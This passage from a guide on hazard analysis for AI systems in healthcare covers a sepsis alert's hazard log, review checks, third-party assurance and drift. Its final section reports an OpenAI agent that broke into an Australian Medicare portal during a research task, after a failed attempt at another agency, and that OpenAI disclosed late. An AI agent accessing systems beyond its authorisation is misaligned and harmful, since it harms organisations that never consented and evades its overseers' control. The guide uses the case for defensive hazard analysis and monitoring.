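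Given the same instructions and the same three conventional systems, including an infusion pump, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. No safety engineers checked the lists independently, so Claude's longer lists may be more complete or just contain more padding.

Tetteh and colleagues tested the tool with 20 requests designed to tempt it into mistakes, such as citing a standard that does not exist. Specific rules on writing raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05.

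Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend treating everything a model writes as a suggestion, with a link to its source, which an expert accepts or rejects and gives a reason. The order of work matters as well. An expert who reads the model's list first may overlook whatever it leaves out, just as the radiologists overlooked abnormalities that the AI had missed. The work could be divided like this:

| Task | Who does it |
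|---|---|
| List every controller, control action and type of unsafe action | Ordinary software, from a control diagram that people have checked |
| Suggest hazards, causes and misuse | People who know the work, and then a language model |
| Find duplicates, missing links and weak arguments | A language model, with people checking its findings |
| Rate risks | People, especially where the rating depends on how someone will react |
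| Close or delete an entry | A named person, who records the reason |

### A reviewer's checks

A reviewer should choose one serious hazard and write down its possible causes before opening the log, because they will find it hard to think of other causes once they have read a well-organised list. They can then check the log for the causes they wrote down.

| What to check | Sign of trouble | What to look for in the sepsis alert's log |
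|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The description covers only the model, its data and its accuracy. | Nurses, doctors, staffing and the ward screen are inside the boundary. |
| Misuse | There are no misuse entries, or all of them concern hackers. | The manager who ranks nurses by their alerts has an entry. |
| Mitigations | An entry names a measure but no test, or a test of something else. | The log shows whether doctors came when paged, and not only whether the pages arrived. |
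| Ratings | A rating has fallen, but the evidence is the same as before. | Each lower rating has a dated result behind it. |
| Dissent | Everybody agreed about everything. | The log includes the ratings people gave before they met. |
| Sources | Every entry comes from the team's own experience. | The team read incident reports from this hospital and others. |

Reviewers should check a lowered rating closely because it can remove a problem from a manager's list. M1, the risk that a nurse takes the lack of an alert as reassurance, is still 1B after the hospital's mitigation. Suppose that a year later the log shows it as 1D, which means less than one death in ten years. Counting deaths could not have justified that change, because by the rule for trials without an accident, it would take about 30 years without a death to be 95% confident of a rate that low. The entry's owner might have other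 evidence, such as records showing that staff now treat nearly every missed patient in time. If there is none, the reviewer should restore the old rating.

A log that records no disagreement is suspicious because people who rate risks separately seldom agree, as the radiotherapy scores show. The most senior person may have spoken first, or the note-taker may have written down only the conclusion. The reviewer can ask each team member privately which rating they would change. A nurse who thinks a risk is rated too low may know something the rest of the team does not.

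### Independence and access

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue for review by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system, because insiders have a conflict of interest. They distinguish *assurance* from an *audit*, which usually takes place after a system is in use and checks its results against a set of requirements. Assurance also examines how people built and run the system, continues throughout its life and recommends improvements.

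The reviewers interview everyone from managers to users, collect documents, data and code, and give the whole system one of four grades. The top three depend on how well the system meets accepted practice, and the fourth is for cases in which the reviewers did not get enough access to judge. Without the fourth grade, a reviewer who never saw the incident reports might approve the parts they did see, and readers would take this as approval of the whole system.

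Kim and colleagues tried their process on two systems. One labelled business documents for a large company, which had already stopped using it. The other was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They describe the evidence as exploratory, and nobody has yet shown that systems become safer after such a review. Although the process is meant to include the people a system affects, none of the 11 people interviewed about the two systems was seeking housing. A review of the sepsis alert should include patients or their families, since an outside engineer, even one independent of the supplier, may know little about being ill on a busy ward.

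A reviewer from outside the team still depends on the supplier if the supplier chooses them, pays them and decides whether they get another contract. An organisation can reduce the pressure on the reviewer by having someone else choose them, fixing the fee in advance and agreeing that they may publish the findings. Outsiders also lack local knowledge, such as which rules the night shift ignores. A good review team for the alert would pair an outside safety engineer with a nurse from another ward.

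The decision whether to carry out an analysis also needs some independence. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 topics for analysis but completed only eight. Seven did not go ahead because nobody had time, and in three cases the person responsible considered an analysis unnecessary. Whoever was in charge of the unit or process always made the decision. Those three analyses may have been unnecessary, but a manager has an obvious reason not to look for problems in their own unit. Somebody else, such as the hospital's safety committee, should be able to overrule the manager.

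### What should reopen an analysis

In the same trial, a new process prompted four of the eight completed analyses, a recent change to an existing process prompted three, and a reported adverse event prompted only one. Changes are a good reason for a new analysis because the organisation can act before anyone is harmed. The log should list in advance the events that will reopen it, so that nobody has to remember to do so.

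| Event | Example for the sepsis alert | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier retrains the model to give earlier warnings. | Test results, and every rating that relies on them |
| New tools or powers | The alert begins to order blood tests by itself. | The control diagram, and scenarios left out because a doctor decides |
| New users or patients | Agency nurses who have never seen the alert cover the night shift. | The description of the system and the table of users' tasks |
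| Drift | The number of alerts changes although the number of patients does not. | The model's error rates and the quality of its data |
| Near miss | A nurse happens to notice a patient with sepsis for whom no alert appeared. | M1 and its mitigation |
| Incident | Another hospital with the same model reports a death. | Every entry with the same cause |

*Drift* is a gradual change in a system's data or performance that occurs without anyone deliberately altering the system. To detect it, the hospital needs to know how much variation is normal. The alert fires 1,140 times a year, or about 95 times a month. If only chance is at work, the monthly count will usually fall between about 75 and 115, since random counts vary by roughly twice their square root. If the count falls to 60, someone should find out whether the ward had fewer patients, a laboratory changed how it reports results, or nurses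 are entering fewer readings.

But counting alerts will not reveal every kind of drift. Only about 13 of the 95 monthly alerts are true. If the model began to miss a third of the patients it used to catch, the total would fall by four or five, too few for anyone to notice. The hospital therefore also has to keep reviewing the records of patients who had sepsis without an alert.

Hospitals can learn from near misses without a patient being harmed, but staff have little reason to report them. A nurse who catches a case in time has done the job well and has other patients to see. The hospital could add one question to the form that staff already complete when they start treatment for sepsis: "Did an alert appear before you suspected it?" Staff would then record each near miss without having to admit a mistake.

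An organisation should also reopen its analysis when it does not yet know whether the AI caused a problem. Gangopadhyay and colleagues mention TruDi, a navigation system for surgeons. After the manufacturer added AI-supported functions, there were reports of wrong positions and injured patients, but the reports did not identify AI as the cause. Waiting for proof would have meant that surgeons kept using the changed device under the old analysis.

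### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an ordinary task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then gained access to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian government by email that its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

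Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government released to parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing a huge number of past runs. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems. | 83 |
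| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, see the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness. | 88 |

The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI may have taken until August to find the incident because the review was large, but that does not explain why it took four weeks to tell the agency after recording the incident.

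In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the unauthorised access and for its response. It says the incident happened during internal training and evaluation. According to Information Age, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Many analyses begin with a product's release, so they would not have covered this agent.

Any developer that runs such agents should now check its own hazard log for the assumptions in this table.

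| Part of the log | Assumption that the incident disproves | Revised entry |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Training and testing happen before the system is in use. | Every run that can reach the internet counts as use. |
| Losses | Harm falls on customers. | Harm can fall on organisations that never agreed to take part. |
| Hazard | An agent is dangerous only if it has a dangerous task. | An agent has access to a system whose owner has not authorised it, whatever its task. |
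| Near misses | A failed attempt to get non-public data is harmless. | A failed attempt stops the run and alerts a person. |
| Rating | Somebody will soon notice a serious breach. | A breach may go unnoticed for weeks, unless tests show otherwise. |
| Mitigation | Reviewing old runs is enough. | Monitoring detects unauthorised access during the run, and testers check this with staged attempts. |
| Response | Sending an email counts as telling the victim. | A named person contacts the organisation until somebody there confirms that they understand. |

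The entry belongs under hazards of intended use because nobody had asked the agent to break in. A developer who looked only for malicious users would not have found this scenario. The failed attempt at the other agency is the most useful detail for a designer because it came before the breach. If that failure had stopped the run, the agent would never have reached the Medicare portal.

The revised rating should rest on more than one case. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed two further incidents as critical and did not discover or disclose them until months later. By then, the company had begun to introduce a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). An outside reviewer could test such a process by staging an incident and measuring how long the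 report takes to reach someone who can stop the agent.

Services Australia also has entries to change in its analysis. Its staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, which could be too long during an ongoing attack. The agency's misuse cases should also include an intruder with no criminal aim, because an agent on a research task may try a portal that any thief would ignore.

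The hospital with the sepsis alert has less to do. Its analysts had left out a scenario in which an intruder changes patients' readings, reasoning that such a person could do the same harm more directly. The Medicare breach does not affect that reasoning, so the scenario can stay out of the log. But the breach may mean that intrusions into health records are more likely than the hospital had assumed, so the analysts should send the report to the head of records security, who is responsible for that risk.
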